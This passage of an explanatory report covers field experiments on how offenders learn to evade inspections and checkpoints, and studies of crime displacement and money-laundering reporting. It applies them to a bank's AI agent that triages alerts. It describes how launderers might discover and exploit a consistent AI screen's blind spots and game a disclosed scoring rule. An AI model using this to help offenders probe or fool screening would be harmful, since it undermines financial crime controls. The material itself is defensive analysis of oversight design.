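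Fish vendors in Chile travel in groups that rotate between markets, usually setting up in each market twice a week. The researchers randomly assigned 83 of 106 groups to inspections and the other 23 to none. Inspectors visited 39 of the 83 groups on a regular schedule, such as every Tuesday at 10 a.m. For the other 44, the researchers changed the day from week to week but kept the number of visits the same. They also randomised whether inspectors came once or twice a week. The inspectors didn't know about the study. A vendor caught with hake lost the fish and paid a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings.

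Inspectors' own records would have left out any hake they failed to find, so the researchers sent 29 mystery shoppers, mostly women in their forties, to try to buy hake at the stalls. The shoppers didn't know which markets had inspections.

| Inspections | Change in share of stalls selling hake | 95% range | Cost per fish saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable | −6 points | −22 to +10 | $13.11 |
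| Unpredictable | −19 points | −38 to −1 | $4.51 |
| Twice a week | −7 points | −26 to +12 | $17.79 |
| Once a week | −16 points | −34 to +1 | $4.13 |

The changes are relative to markets without inspections, where sales also fell sharply over the month. The ranges are calculated from the published standard errors. The effect of predictable visits is indistinguishable from zero, but its range includes a fairly large benefit. The ranges for predictable and unpredictable visits overlap, but comparing the two effects directly is more precise because both use the same comparison group. If predictability made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance only about 4% of the time (p = 0.036).

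The result for frequency is much weaker. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak write that frequent visits backfired, but a gap of that size would arise by chance more than a quarter of the time if frequency made no difference (p = 0.28). The costs per fish are just as uncertain, since they depend on the same estimates. The evidence is clearer that unpredictability was cheap, adding about 10% to the cost of inspections because Sernapesca had to keep staff on call for longer.

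### When inspectors come, and how to pass

Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak explain the results with a model in which vendors learn two things. One is when and where inspectors come. A vendor starts with a vague belief that inspections are rare, and after each market day he updates his belief about that market. If inspectors only visit the Tuesday market, he stops selling hake there and keeps selling it at the Friday one.

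An offender learns from each inspection where inspectors look and which excuses they accept, so the more inspections he has seen, the more likely he is to avoid a fine.

Suppose that selling hake earns a vendor $20 a day and that he thinks there is a 15% chance of an inspection. The expected fine is $30, so he doesn't sell. Then he learns a trick that costs him $3 a day and gets him past 60% of inspections. His expected fine falls to $12, and he gains $5 a day by selling. If more frequent visits convince him that the chance of an inspection is 30%, the expected fine is $24 even with the trick, and he stops again. (These numbers are invented and ignore the confiscated fish.)

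More visits can therefore reduce or increase sales, depending on whether the vendor's fear or his skill at evasion grows faster. In the researchers' simulations, frequent inspections worked better at first, then worse as vendors learned tricks, and better again in the long run. The experiment lasted only a month, so even a clear result against frequent visits might not have held for a permanent programme.

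Some evidence suggests that vendors learned the timetable. Some inspectors always came to the same market on the same weekday, while others came to different markets on different weekdays. After the same number of visits, vendors on the varied schedule cut their sales by 9 points more in the second half of the month than vendors on the fixed one. But Sernapesca chose which market to visit within each group, partly for convenience, so this comparison isn't randomised. The researchers also didn't register their tests of the learning model in advance.

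The evidence that vendors learned how to pass inspections is more striking. Some hid the hake in a cooler behind the price board and sold it to customers who asked. Others put it on ice and said they had caught it in August, before the ban. Selling frozen hake in September was also illegal, but inspectors were much less likely to fine vendors for it. The excuse was often false. Many vendors admitted to the mystery shoppers that the fish was fresh, and stalls with freezers were no more likely to sell "frozen" hake than stalls without them.

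By the end of the month, nearly 70% of the stalls still selling hake in inspected areas hid it or sold it as frozen. After a fourth visit, almost all of them did. But among all vendors in the inspected groups, across the whole inspection period, only about 7% sold "frozen" hake and 3% hid it. In markets more than 10 kilometres from any inspected one, the shoppers found no vendors doing either.

Because of these tricks, counting only the hake on display would overstate the effect of inspections. Inspections of all kinds together cut visible sales of fresh hake by 18 percentage points but total sales by only 13, and the 13-point drop isn't statistically significant. A bank that counts only the cases its investigators confirm would likewise miss the offences that people manage to hide.

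Sernapesca also tried leaflets, posters and letters asking shoppers not to buy hake in September. Where it used these without inspections, sales fell by about 13 percentage points and the mystery shoppers found no hidden or frozen hake. The government chose to expand the campaign rather than the unpredictable inspections, partly because it expected vendors to find new ways around inspectors. This was reasonable, since vendors had found many tricks within a month.

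### Three roads in Rajasthan

Before 2010, police in the Indian state of Rajasthan hardly ever tested drivers for alcohol. *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Duflo, Banerjee and Keniston, 2019) describes an experiment in which the state police introduced evening checkpoints at randomly chosen police stations. It began with a pilot at 40 stations in 2010 and expanded to 183 in 2011.

The chief of each station named the three best roads for catching drunk drivers. At some stations, officers always set up their checkpoints on the best road, and on the same day of the week when possible. At others, the researchers chose one of the three roads at random for each checkpoint. The remaining stations had no checkpoints.

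Fixed checkpoints had no significant effect on accidents or deaths. In areas with rotating checkpoints, night accidents fell by 29% and night deaths by 30% over the campaign and the three months after it. The paper's abstract gives smaller reductions for rotating checkpoints, of 17% and 25%, but its results section gives those figures for fixed and rotating checkpoints combined. So does J-PAL's *Deterring Drunk Driving in India*, a summary from a research centre that runs such trials. The difference in effect between fixed and rotating checkpoints is statistically significant for accidents but not for deaths.

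Where checkpoints rotated, accidents fell by 29% at night but rose by nearly 10% during the day, perhaps because some people started drinking earlier. Only about a third of accidents happened at night, so a 10% daytime rise would cancel roughly two-thirds of the fall at night. But the extra daytime accidents don't seem to have been fatal, so the fall in deaths is probably a real gain.

The number of drunk drivers caught shows how quickly people learned. If nobody had adapted, the fixed checkpoints would have caught more, because they were on the best road for catching drunk drivers. At stations with one checkpoint a week, they did catch more in the first two weeks, but at stations with two or three a week, this advantage disappeared within those two weeks. As the campaign went on, the fixed checkpoints caught fewer drunk drivers per night, while the rotating ones didn't decline. In the earlier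 example with two types of alert, a fixed rule did better as long as few offenders knew about it, and in Rajasthan that period was very short.

Rotating checkpoints were harder to predict than fixed ones, but they also covered three roads instead of one. No station visited all three roads in a published order, which would have kept the coverage while making the checkpoints predictable. The Chilean experiment has a milder form of the same problem, since regular schedules tended to concentrate visits on one of a group's markets. Part of the apparent benefit of unpredictability may therefore come from checking every road or market.

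Rotating checkpoints also made it hard to tell when the campaign had ended. In the three months after the last checkpoint, night accidents in those areas stayed almost as far below normal as during the campaign.

### How many checkpoints on the main road?

Duflo and colleagues used the data to estimate what drivers believed and how much they disliked meeting the police, then searched for the best way to use 20 checkpoints in 90 days. In their model, a driver who doesn't drink and drive on a road learns nothing about the checks there. Drivers start out thinking that a crackdown lasts about three days and that the police almost never check the third road.

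Given those beliefs, the best plan spreads the 20 checkpoints over 82 days and puts 7 of them (35%) on the most popular road. The campaign has to be long because drivers expect it to end quickly, and it has to include the minor roads because drivers think those roads are safe until they meet the police there. The researchers estimate this plan would cut drunk driving by 36%, or by 25% if officers skipped as many checkpoints as they did in the experiment.

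The best plan changes if drivers already know roughly how the police behave. It then takes only 21 days and puts 75% of the checkpoints on the main road. These drivers know they could be caught on any road, so the police only need to show as many drivers as possible that a crackdown has begun. This plan would cut drunk driving by an estimated 90%.

These figures are much less reliable than the experimental results. In the trial's registration, which has the same title, Banerjee (2017) put half the checks on the less popular roads, compared with 65% in the later estimate. The model also doesn't reproduce the fall in accidents well. When the researchers ran their main analysis on data simulated from it, fixed checkpoints did slightly better than rotating ones, the opposite of the trial's result. The simulated result matched the trial's only after they adjusted for differences between districts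 instead of police stations.

Still, the best mix plausibly depends on what offenders believe at the start. A bank that has never reviewed its cleared alerts is closer to Rajasthan in 2010, where drivers had to discover that the minor roads weren't safe from police, than to a place where everyone knows the police's routine.

### Air monitors with a published calendar

Both experiments were short and dealt with new enforcement, but evidence from a long-running American programme suggests that predictable checks still matter once everyone has settled into a routine. Under the Clean Air Act, many monitors of particle pollution take a reading only one day in six, on dates the Environmental Protection Agency publishes in advance. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) compared satellite readings for days with and without monitoring and found that the air was significantly dirtier on the unmonitored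 days.

The calendar wasn't randomised, but a six-day cycle moves through all the days of the week, so differences between weekdays and weekends can't easily explain the gap. Zou also found that the gap was larger when an area was at greater risk of breaking federal limits, when polluters and local governments had most to gain from a clean reading.

### Paid to fool an app in Kenya

In these cases, people avoided checks by changing when or where they broke the rules. An experiment in Kenya tested whether people would instead change how they appeared to an algorithm, which is closer to what a launderer does with a forged invoice.

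Many Kenyans borrow small sums through apps that set loan sizes based on how applicants use their phones. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, built a similar app and recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in and around Nairobi to use it. It recorded more than 1,000 features of phone use, such as the number of calls and texts, but not their content. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid users according to how the app classified them.

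In some weeks the app paid people to change one behaviour, for instance 3 shillings for each text they sent. Each extra cent offered per text led people to send about 25 more texts a week, but an extra cent per person called during working hours led them to call only 0.5 more people on average. Outgoing calls and texts were easier to change than incoming ones, and the average length of calls was easier to change than the variation in their length. People at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found gaming 2.5 times as easy as those at the 10th.

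In other weeks the app offered users up to 1,000 shillings, roughly $10, if it guessed that they were, for example, high earners. Some users saw how the app made its guess, while others had to work it out. In a later version of the study, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) report that disclosing an ordinary scoring rule reduced its performance by 23%.

They also tested a rule designed to withstand gaming. An ordinary rule gives the most weight to the behaviours that best predicted income before anyone had a reason to fake them. For their rule, the researchers also estimated how hard each behaviour was to fake, and chose weights that should predict best after people have responded. A behaviour that is easy to fake gets less weight, even if it used to be a good predictor. Disclosing this rule reduced its performance by only 9%, and on average it classified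 people more accurately than the ordinary rule.

A bank could apply the same principle by giving an invoice less weight than several years of ordinary account history, which is much harder to fake. But the researchers used simple rules based on three behaviours, with weights they could set directly. A language model has no such list of weights, so a bank would probably have to write the principle into its policy and test whether the agent followed it.

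Updating a rule after each round of gaming may work poorly. In one of the 2020 paper's simulations, a rule retrained only on the latest round kept switching between relying on the behaviour that was easiest to fake and discounting it. The researchers chose that example to show how retraining can fail, so it doesn't show how often this happens. A bank that rewrote its agent's instructions after every scandal could have the same problem.

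The experiment made gaming easier than it would be at a bank. The researchers discussed with participants how to change each behaviour, and nobody lost anything by trying. Even before any gaming, the scores were weak, with a dozen features of phone use explaining only about 2% of the differences in income. The 23% is the gap between people who saw the rule and people who didn't, so it mainly measures what people do with a rule once they know it. A launderer would first have to discover what the agent relies on.

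### From inspections to triage

Offenders can learn which cases an AI agent treats as innocent, but if the agent reviews every alert, there are no unchecked times or places for them to find. The randomised schedules in Chile and Rajasthan, like the American monitoring calendar, are therefore better evidence about how a bank should check its agent's work than about the agent itself.

Suppose a bank's staff re-examine only those alerts, among the ones its AI agent has cleared, that involve more than $5,000. Offenders who learn this rule can keep their transactions below $5,000, just as drivers can avoid a checkpoint that is always on the main road. The experiments support giving every kind of cleared alert some chance of a second look, with a higher chance where a missed crime would do the most harm, but they don't show what those chances should be.

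Random checks could deter offenders less at a bank. A vendor can see an inspector at the next stall, and a driver can see a roadblock, but a launderer usually can't tell whether a person reviewed his cleared payment. Random reviews would therefore deter him only if the bank announced them or visibly acted on the results.

The inspectors' leniency towards "frozen" hake is the closest match to an AI agent's habit. Inspectors often let this kind of illicit case through, and vendors discovered it within a month without seeing any written rule. They needed only a few inspections and perhaps some gossip. The inspectors were human, so offenders can find and exploit a weakness even when the reviewer isn't perfectly consistent.

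But the researchers didn't randomise that leniency. They varied only when and how often inspectors came, and all the inspectors were supposed to follow the same search protocol. The experiment therefore can't show whether vendors would have learned more slowly from inspectors who disagreed about frozen fish, or faster from an agent that accepted the excuse every time. That comparison matters most for deciding whether consistency makes an agent easier to exploit.

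The experiments make criminals' use of simple methods a weaker reason to doubt that launderers learn. The market vendors, drunk drivers and phone users in these studies adapted within weeks when the reward was clear, and their methods were simple too, such as putting fish on ice or taking another road. But they also got frequent feedback, with some vendors seeing five or more inspections in a month. The results therefore probably apply better to card fraudsters and organisers with many accounts than to someone who launders money through a single account.

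The missing experiment would randomly assign people to different kinds of reviewer. It could use the test proposed earlier, in which people design cases over several rounds and lose something when they fail. Each person could face one of three screens, without being told how it decides: a single AI agent, the same agent with a person re-examining a random fifth of the cases it clears, or a team of analysts who follow the same written policy, with one analyst picked at random for each case. The screens would need similar miss rates at the start, because otherwise a difference in accuracy could be mistaken for a difference in how easy they are to learn. If consistency is a weakness, misses should rise faster over the rounds against the single agent than against the other two screens.

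Such an experiment needn't be very large. With 200 people facing each screen and one case each in the final round, it would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference between a 10% and a 20% miss rate. The Kenyan study had more than twice as many participants as this would require. Letting people share or sell what they learned would be more realistic, but the researchers would then have to compare whole groups rather than individuals and would need many more participants.

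## When one route is closed, how much offending moves to another?

When police in Rajasthan rotated their checkpoints, some drunk driving may have moved from night to day. Criminologists call this displacement: offending moves to another place, time, method or target when something blocks it. If nearly all offending moved, a bank would gain little by fixing a weakness in its AI agent, because launderers would find another weakness. But enforcement can also reduce offending beyond the places or methods it targets, which criminologists call diffusion of benefits.

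Suppose a gang uses stolen card details to buy phones from an online shop, and the shop's new screening system starts blocking the gang's orders. The table shows what could happen next.

| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| Place | The gang orders from the shop's website in another country |
| Time | It orders at weekends, when fewer reviewers are working |
| Target | It buys from a different shop |
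| Method | It places smaller orders |
| Type of offence | It gives up card fraud and applies for loans in other people's names |
| Offender | It stops, and another gang takes over its supply of stolen cards |
| Diffusion of benefits | It also stops ordering from a sister shop that has no new screen |

These categories often overlap online, where a different website can be both a new place and a new target. Garantex, a cryptocurrency exchange under US sanctions, moved its operations to a successor called Grinex, according to US Treasury findings reported in ICIJ's *Cryptocurrency exchange Garantex lives on despite sanctions, new report unveils* (2025). Garantex's customers could carry on much as before.

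### Measuring how much moved

The weighted displacement quotient, which the criminologists Bowers and Johnson introduced in 2003, compares offences before and after enforcement in three areas. A is the target area, B is a buffer area where offenders might go instead, and C is a control area that the enforcement shouldn't affect. With 0 for before and 1 for after, the quotient is:

(B1/C1 − B0/C0) / (A1/C1 − A0/C0)

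Suppose offences fall from 100 to 70 in the target area, rise from 200 to 212 in the buffer and stay at 1,000 in the control area. The top of the fraction is 0.212 − 0.200 = 0.012, and the bottom is 0.07 − 0.10 = −0.03. The quotient is −0.4, so 40% of the gain was displaced. Enforcement removed 30 offences from the target area, but 12 appeared in the buffer, for a net reduction of 18.

A positive quotient means offending fell in the buffer too, while one below −1 means the buffer gained more offences than the target area lost.

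The choice of control area can change the result. If offences there had risen from 1,000 to 1,060, the 6% rise in the buffer would only have matched the general trend, and the quotient would have been zero. The quotient also misses offenders who move beyond the buffer, and it is unstable when offending in the target area hardly changes, because its denominator is then close to zero.

### What the reviews found

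The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* summarizes a review by Guerette and Bowers (2009) of 102 evaluations of projects that made particular crimes harder or riskier to commit. Across 572 checks, the review found displacement in 26% and diffusion of benefits (crime also falling outside the project's target) in 27%. In 13 evaluations that allowed a comparison of sizes, displacement to other places was on average smaller than the reduction in crime the projects achieved.

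The near-equal totals hide a difference between kinds of displacement.

| What could move | Checks | Displacement found | Diffusion found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Type of offence | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |

Place was the only row in which diffusion was more common than displacement. In the other four rows combined, the reviewers found displacement in 28% of checks and diffusion in 17%. A launderer trying to get past an AI agent is more likely to change his method than his neighbourhood, so the overall totals are a little too reassuring for a bank. The percentages also show how often researchers noticed some movement, not how much offending moved.

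Most of the later evidence concerns hot-spot policing, in which police concentrate on a few streets or addresses with a lot of crime. *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* (Braga, Turchan and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 65 studies containing 78 tests. Crime or disorder fell noticeably in 62 of the tests, and on average it also fell slightly in the surrounding areas. According to the College of Policing's *Hot spots policing*, only one study found statistically significant displacement. In some others, crime did move. Foot patrols in Philadelphia cut violent street crime by 23% and pushed some of it into nearby streets, but they prevented more crime than they moved.

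*The effects of hot spots policing on violence* (Turchan and Braga, 2024), the latest meta-analysis, covers 32 studies with 38 tests. It found significant reductions in violence and no evidence that violent crime had moved elsewhere. It reuses data from the earlier review, so it isn't independent confirmation.

Researchers who check only nearby areas could miss offenders who travel further. But *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, a review of 43 studies of enforcement in larger areas, also found that displacement was uncommon.

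### Bogotá's property crime

*Place-Based Interventions at Scale* (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2021) describes a very large experiment in Bogotá, Colombia, that suggests the opposite. In 2016 the city and the researchers randomly assigned 1,919 streets to extra police patrols, better services such as lighting and clean-up, both, or neither. On the 756 streets with extra patrols, police time rose from about 92 minutes a day to 169. The programme lasted eight months, and the researchers also tracked crime on nearly 78,000 other streets within 250 metres.

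Blattman and colleagues concluded that the two measures together could not have cut the city's total crime by more than 2%. In the 2019 version of their paper, they estimated that reported crimes fell by about 100 on the streets that got patrols or services but rose by about 800 in the city as a whole, which implies some 900 extra crimes nearby. Dividing the change nearby by the change on the treated streets gives a quotient of about −9. That number shouldn't be taken literally, because neither the fall of 100 nor the citywide rise is distinguishable from zero.

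The difference between types of crime is more informative. The direct and nearby effects add up to 990 more property crimes and 177 fewer violent crimes. Neither change is statistically significant alone, but the difference between them is. Blattman and colleagues suggest that a thief who meets a patrol still wants the money and steals elsewhere, whereas a fight that a patrol prevents may not happen anywhere else. Money laundering is much closer to theft, since the launderer still has the cash after a bank turns him away.

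The experiment's size may explain why it found displacement that other studies missed. Spread over 78,000 streets, 900 extra crimes is about one for every 86 streets in eight months. The median hot-spot study had fewer than 30 hot spots in each group, far too few to detect such a small effect. But an effect this small is hard to estimate even in an experiment as large as Bogotá's, so the experiment is good evidence that extra patrols achieved little overall and weaker evidence that they increased property crime.

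### Why offenders often stay put

Switching to another place, target or method takes effort, skill and contacts. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, offenders prefer the ones they already know, so those who do move tend not to go far. A drug dealer who changes corners may lose his customers and find that a rival controls the new corner. The National Institute of Justice's *Do Prevention and Deterrence Programs Displace Crime to Other Areas* describes a study in Jersey City in which offenders resisted moving, partly because they preferred what was familiar and partly because a new site carried new risks. Even a determined offender needs time to learn another method, and he commits fewer crimes in the meantime.

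Many offenders aren't that determined. Someone who steals the odd item from a local supermarket probably won't cross town when the shop installs better security. Career criminals and people who offend for money are more likely to look for an alternative.

Some measures against financial crime have also reduced it without apparent displacement. New identification procedures greatly reduced cheque fraud in Sweden, and researchers found no sign of a shift to the other crimes they checked. Tighter security at cash machines in New York and Los Angeles in the early 1990s reduced crime there without an apparent rise in other robberies. However, the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing warns that some displacement cannot be detected, for instance if offenders switch to internet fraud or to crimes that victims rarely report.

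How hard it is for a launderer to move depends on what he has to replace. The café owner from the earlier example would have to explain his business to a new bank. An organiser with 200 mule accounts can use another one, and he has the contacts to open more at other banks or in other countries.

### Websites that came back within a day

The best measurements of online displacement come from studies of booters, websites that sell attacks to flood a victim's internet connection with traffic. Customers need no technical skill and can subscribe for a few dollars a month. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) examines what happened after police seized many of these sites.

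In December 2022 the FBI seized 48 of the largest booters, about half of those operating. Of the seized sites, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours, and most used a nearly identical address. In May 2023 police seized 11 booters, nine of them for the second time, and all 11 came back.

The sites that returned after the first seizures had 80–90% fewer visits than the originals, which suggests that a seizure does lasting damage to a particular seller. But the number of attacks, which fell by 20–40% after the first seizures, was back to normal within about six weeks, and the second seizures had little effect on it. Part of the first fall may have been seasonal, because two of the four main sources of attack data also showed a significant drop the previous Christmas, when there were no seizures.

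Vu and colleagues suggest that new booters replaced the old ones, or that customers found other services or other ways to attack. Moving was easy for at least some customers. About a quarter of the internet addresses that visited any seized site visited more than one seized site, so many people already knew of alternatives or quickly looked for them.

The benefits of the seizures also spread somewhat beyond the seized booters. A major website that listed booters shut itself down after the first seizures, and users of a large hacking forum became more likely to say that they feared arrest. Of the 48 seized booters, 23 never returned.

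Some operators plan for closure. After an earlier round of seizures in December 2018, one booter's new address was among the world's million most popular within three days. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) found that somebody had registered that address in June and left it unused until the seizure. A launderer who keeps spare accounts open prepares in much the same way.

PayPal also tried to close a route in 2017 by shutting down accounts linked to booters. The booters' income fell significantly, but their operators switched to cryptocurrency. According to Vu and colleagues, making payment less convenient can still disrupt the trade. A screen can therefore do some good even when everyone it blocks eventually finds another method, as long as that method is slower, more expensive or harder for customers to use.

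### A marketplace that moved its merchants

Moving was even easier for Huione Guarantee, a marketplace on the messaging service Telegram that served scammers and money launderers. Markets like this hold the buyer's payment until the seller delivers, which lets criminals trade with people they have no reason to trust.

In May 2025 Telegram banned thousands of Huione's channels, and Huione announced that its market was closing. The British think tank RUSI says this was closer to a rebranding, because Huione encouraged its merchants to move to Tudou Guarantee, another market in which it owned a large stake. *How Telegram’s Ban on Huione and Xinbi Has Reshaped the Guarantee Services*, by the cryptocurrency-tracing firm TRM Labs, reports that Tudou's daily incoming transactions rose nearly 70-fold. Merchants kept using the same cryptocurrency wallets. Another tracing firm, Elliptic, found that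 Tudou's volume had come to match Huione's former level, according to crypto.news' *Crypto darknet markets surge on Telegram after Huione Guarantee shutdown*.

Schneier on Security's *Telegram Hosting World’s Largest Darknet Market* (2026) cites Elliptic's later finding that these markets shrank briefly, then grew bigger than ever. Tudou and its main rival together handled close to $2 billion a month. Tudou closed in early 2026 under pressure from Chinese law enforcement, but by then it had handled a further $14.6 billion, according to RUSI.

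These volumes fit poorly with the idea that money-motivated offenders usually give up when a route closes. They don't prove that displacement was complete, because demand for the markets' services may have been growing anyway, and there is no control group to show what would have happened without the ban.

Huione's merchants had unusually good reasons to move because they already had a destination that would guarantee their trades. Other criminals on Telegram find it harder to establish trust. *Where is Dmitry going* (2024) looked at mainly Russian-speaking channels and found only a small fraction of the trust-building mechanisms that criminal forums use. It concludes that an occasional visitor could use such channels for low-value crime at most. *A Bulletproof Business* (2026), which studies advertisements for web hosting that ignores complaints and police requests, similarly predicts that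 removing Telegram communities would damage sellers' visibility and customers' trust more than the hosting itself.

Police might therefore do more lasting damage by making a market unreliable than by closing it. In an online experiment, *How to Disrupt a Market* (2026) found that disrupting only some deliveries made trade less efficient and reduced sellers' earnings. Real criminals may respond differently, but a bank could apply the idea by stopping some of a professional launderer's transfers at unpredictable times, so that his clients couldn't be sure their money would arrive.

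Displacement can even help the police if they know where offenders will go. After police seized the darknet market AlphaBay, many of its users moved to a rival, Hansa, which the Dutch police were secretly monitoring. A bank that plans to tighten one check could likewise first strengthen its checks on the route offenders are most likely to use instead.

Motives other than money can also keep offending going after a closure. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) found that communities sharing fake sexual images of real people, often for free, withstood new laws and disruption to their platforms. There were signs that users moved between sites.

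The takedown studies suggest that online offending moves more readily than street crime when customers or merchants already know of an alternative. But these studies mostly cover markets with many customers. A small-time launderer who relies on one account is probably more like the Swedish cheque fraudsters.

### Moving away from a closed route, or towards an open one

Displacement begins when somebody closes a route. For example, a bank's agent starts escalating cash deposits, and the launderers who made them switch to forged invoices. The same switch is exploitation if the agent still clears their cash deposits but they hear that forged invoices let them move larger sums, because it began when they found an open route.

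Closing a route can displace only the offending that used it, but an open route can also attract people who had not been blocked elsewhere. In the earlier example of the plausible invoices, 90 launderers copied a method that already worked for 20 others. The reviews of displacement don't measure how often this happens, because every study in them starts with new enforcement. Evidence that displacement is usually partial is therefore no reason to expect that few offenders will exploit an agent's blind spot.

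Closing one route can lead offenders to exploit another. A launderer who loses his usual method has to look for a new one, and he may find a blind spot that also attracts launderers whose old methods still work.

A bank can't see any of this in its screening data, because the data include only the illicit cases the screen catches. Suppose the numbers in the quotient example are a bank's confirmed cases, with A for cash deposits, B for payments with invoices and C for everything else, and that the bank catches every case at first. It then tightens its checks on cash, and cash cases fall from 100 to 70. Of the 30 launderers who stop using cash, 12 switch to a kind of forged invoice that the agent always clears. The bank still records 200 invoice cases, so the quotient is zero and there appears to be no displacement.

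Now suppose that 30 of the launderers already in group B copy the same forgery. Recorded invoice cases fall to 170, and the quotient becomes +1. The bank can't distinguish this exploitation from diffusion of benefits in its records, so it would conclude that its cash checks had also prevented 30 invoice cases, when the true number of invoice cases had risen to 212.

Vu and colleagues avoided this problem by taking some of their data from decoy machines, which logged attacks whichever booter had launched them, rather than relying on the seized websites' records. A bank's nearest equivalent is to re-examine a random sample of the alerts its agent has cleared. In this example, the agent clears 42 illicit cases, so a 5% sample would contain about two of them. Two cases might be enough to reveal the forgery, but not to measure how far it had spread. The sample would also miss the other 18 launderers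 who stopped depositing cash, and the bank couldn't tell whether they had given up or opened accounts elsewhere.

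## What do money laundering figures show about screening and adaptation?

Governments publish figures on what happens to cases escalated to the authorities after triage. Like a bank's own records, these figures leave out the illicit cases that were cleared in triage. They still show roughly how far escalated cases get, and some research on laundered money offers hints about how offenders adapt.

### Millions of reports and a few thousand convictions

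American firms send suspicious activity reports to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 4.8 million reports in the year to September 2025, up from 4.3 million three years earlier. The National Crime Agency's *SARs Annual Report Annexes* count 866,616 in the United Kingdom in the year to March 2025. More than four-fifths of the UK reports came from banks, building societies and electronic payment firms.

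Each EU country collects its own reports. Germany received 374,693 in 2025, 41% more than the year before, according to PayTechLaw's *FIU Annual Report 2025*, a commentary on the German authorities' figures. Spain received 21,667, according to *Main activity data in 2025* (2026) from Sepblac, its financial intelligence unit. Lithuania received about 102,000, according to *Money laundering prevention* from FCIS, its financial crime police.

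Lithuania therefore received nearly five times as many reports as Spain, which has about 17 times as many people. Lithuania is home to many payment firms with customers across Europe, which probably explains part of the difference. The number of reports doesn't measure how much laundering goes on.

The table gives the most recent figures for each stage. They come from different years and places, so dividing one row by another would be misleading.

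| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts | Not in these figures | Not in these figures | Not in these figures |
| Reports filed | 4.8 million | 866,616 | 374,693 in Germany, 21,667 in Spain |
| Signs of use | About 10% of the tax authority's criminal investigations began with one | Helped with 36% of the value of criminal assets frozen or seized | 12,404 pieces of intelligence passed on in Spain |
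| Convictions | 2,795 FBI suspects linked to financial reports | 3,756 for money laundering in England and Wales | No comparable total |
| Money taken | $454 million forfeited in the tax authority's cases | £345 million, excluding Scotland | Under 2% of estimated proceeds |

An investigation is much more likely to use a report than to begin with one. In 2025, 88.6% of the cases opened by criminal investigators at the IRS, the US tax authority, had at least one report from a bank or other business about the main suspect, but only 11.7% started from such a report. Both percentages include routine reports of large cash transactions as well as suspicious activity reports. The FBI found reports connected to 39% of its active investigations into complex financial crime and 48% of those into organised drug crime.

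Only about 20,000 suspicious activity reports, or roughly one in 240, named suspects in the five types of FBI investigation that FinCEN lists. The others may still have been useful, because many other agencies also use the reports. Police and other authorities searched FinCEN's data nearly 64 million times in the year, though many of those searches were probably automatic.

Investigators reviewed an average of more than 400 reports per case (16,172 in total) for the 37 successful prosecutions they nominated for FinCEN's annual awards. A report that looks unimportant by itself may show that two suspects share an address or a business partner. When a triage agent wrongly clears an alert, the police may therefore lose background they would have needed years later in a case about somebody else.

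British figures are similar. The Home Office's progress report *Economic Crime Plan 2* (2025) gives 3,756 convictions for money laundering in England and Wales in 2024. Laundering was the main offence in 1,036 of these, and in the rest the offender received a heavier sentence for another crime, such as drug dealing. Nobody knows how many of the 3,756 cases involved a suspicious activity report.

The Home Office tried to estimate the reports' contribution from a database in which investigators can tick a box if a report helped them. In the year to March 2023, reports helped to freeze or seize £230 million, or 36% of the total. They also helped with at least 73 convictions, for laundering or other crimes. The Home Office treats these numbers as minimums. Police often aren't told that information came from a bank's report, and an investigator may have forgotten the report by the time a court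 rules on the money.

### What a rise in reports can mean

Europol's 2017 estimate that a tenth of reports led to further investigation is now largely out of date. The newer national figures measure different things, but they suggest that the authorities' use of reports hasn't kept up with the number they receive. Between 2023 and 2025, reports to the Spanish unit rose by 56%, while the intelligence it passed to police, tax inspectors and others rose by 24%. The German unit passed on significantly fewer analyses in 2025, even though it received a record number of reports.

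One possible reason is that banks report more cases they don't really find suspicious. A bank that misses a launderer can face a very large fine, while an unnecessary report costs it little. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in civil penalties in the 2025 fiscal year, including one on TD Bank. Other possible reasons are that the authorities have too few analysts, combine several reports into one analysis, or have become more selective about what they pass on.

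Fear of fines could hide a failing agent. In the earlier queue of 10,000 alerts, the agent escalates 180 illicit alerts and 980 harmless ones, so investigators who judge every case correctly file 180 reports. If a rival bank then receives a large fine and managers tell the investigators to report every escalated alert, they file 1,160 reports, more than six times as many, without finding any more crime.

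If launderers then copy the plausible invoices, the agent misses 110 illicit alerts instead of 20. The bank now misses more than half of its illicit alerts, but its investigators still file 1,070 reports, only 8% fewer than before the launderers adapted. Because this is far more than the original 180, the bank appears to the authorities to have become much more vigilant.

British officials seem to recognise the problem. In the National Crime Agency's *NECC Annual Report 2025-2026*, the director of the National Economic Crime Centre says she wants to move from compliance-driven activity to a sharper focus on threat and harm. That is sensible, but an agent trained or instructed to satisfy the current rules will probably keep producing the kind of report those rules reward.

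### How much money do criminals lose?

Europol's best-known estimate was that authorities in the EU confiscated 1.1% of criminal proceeds from 2010 to 2014. Each year they provisionally seized about €2.4 billion, or 2.2% of an estimated €110 billion, and finally confiscated €1.2 billion, according to the Irish Examiner's *Europol report shows €2.4bn out of €110bn criminal assets frozen*.

Newer estimates are only slightly higher, if at all. Europol's *The Other Side of the Coin* (2023) says that police confiscate less than 2% of the yearly proceeds of organised crime. European ministers still cited that figure after the EU adopted stronger confiscation rules in 2024, according to Agence Europe's *Faced with a confiscation rate of less than 2%, European ministers make*. Agence Europe's *EU law enforcement agencies still only succeed in recovering a tiny proportion* quotes another Europol calculation,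 which compares seizures with the revenues of nine criminal markets. Authorities seized 4.4% of those revenues if they totalled €92 billion, the low estimate, or 2.2% if they totalled €188 billion, the high estimate.

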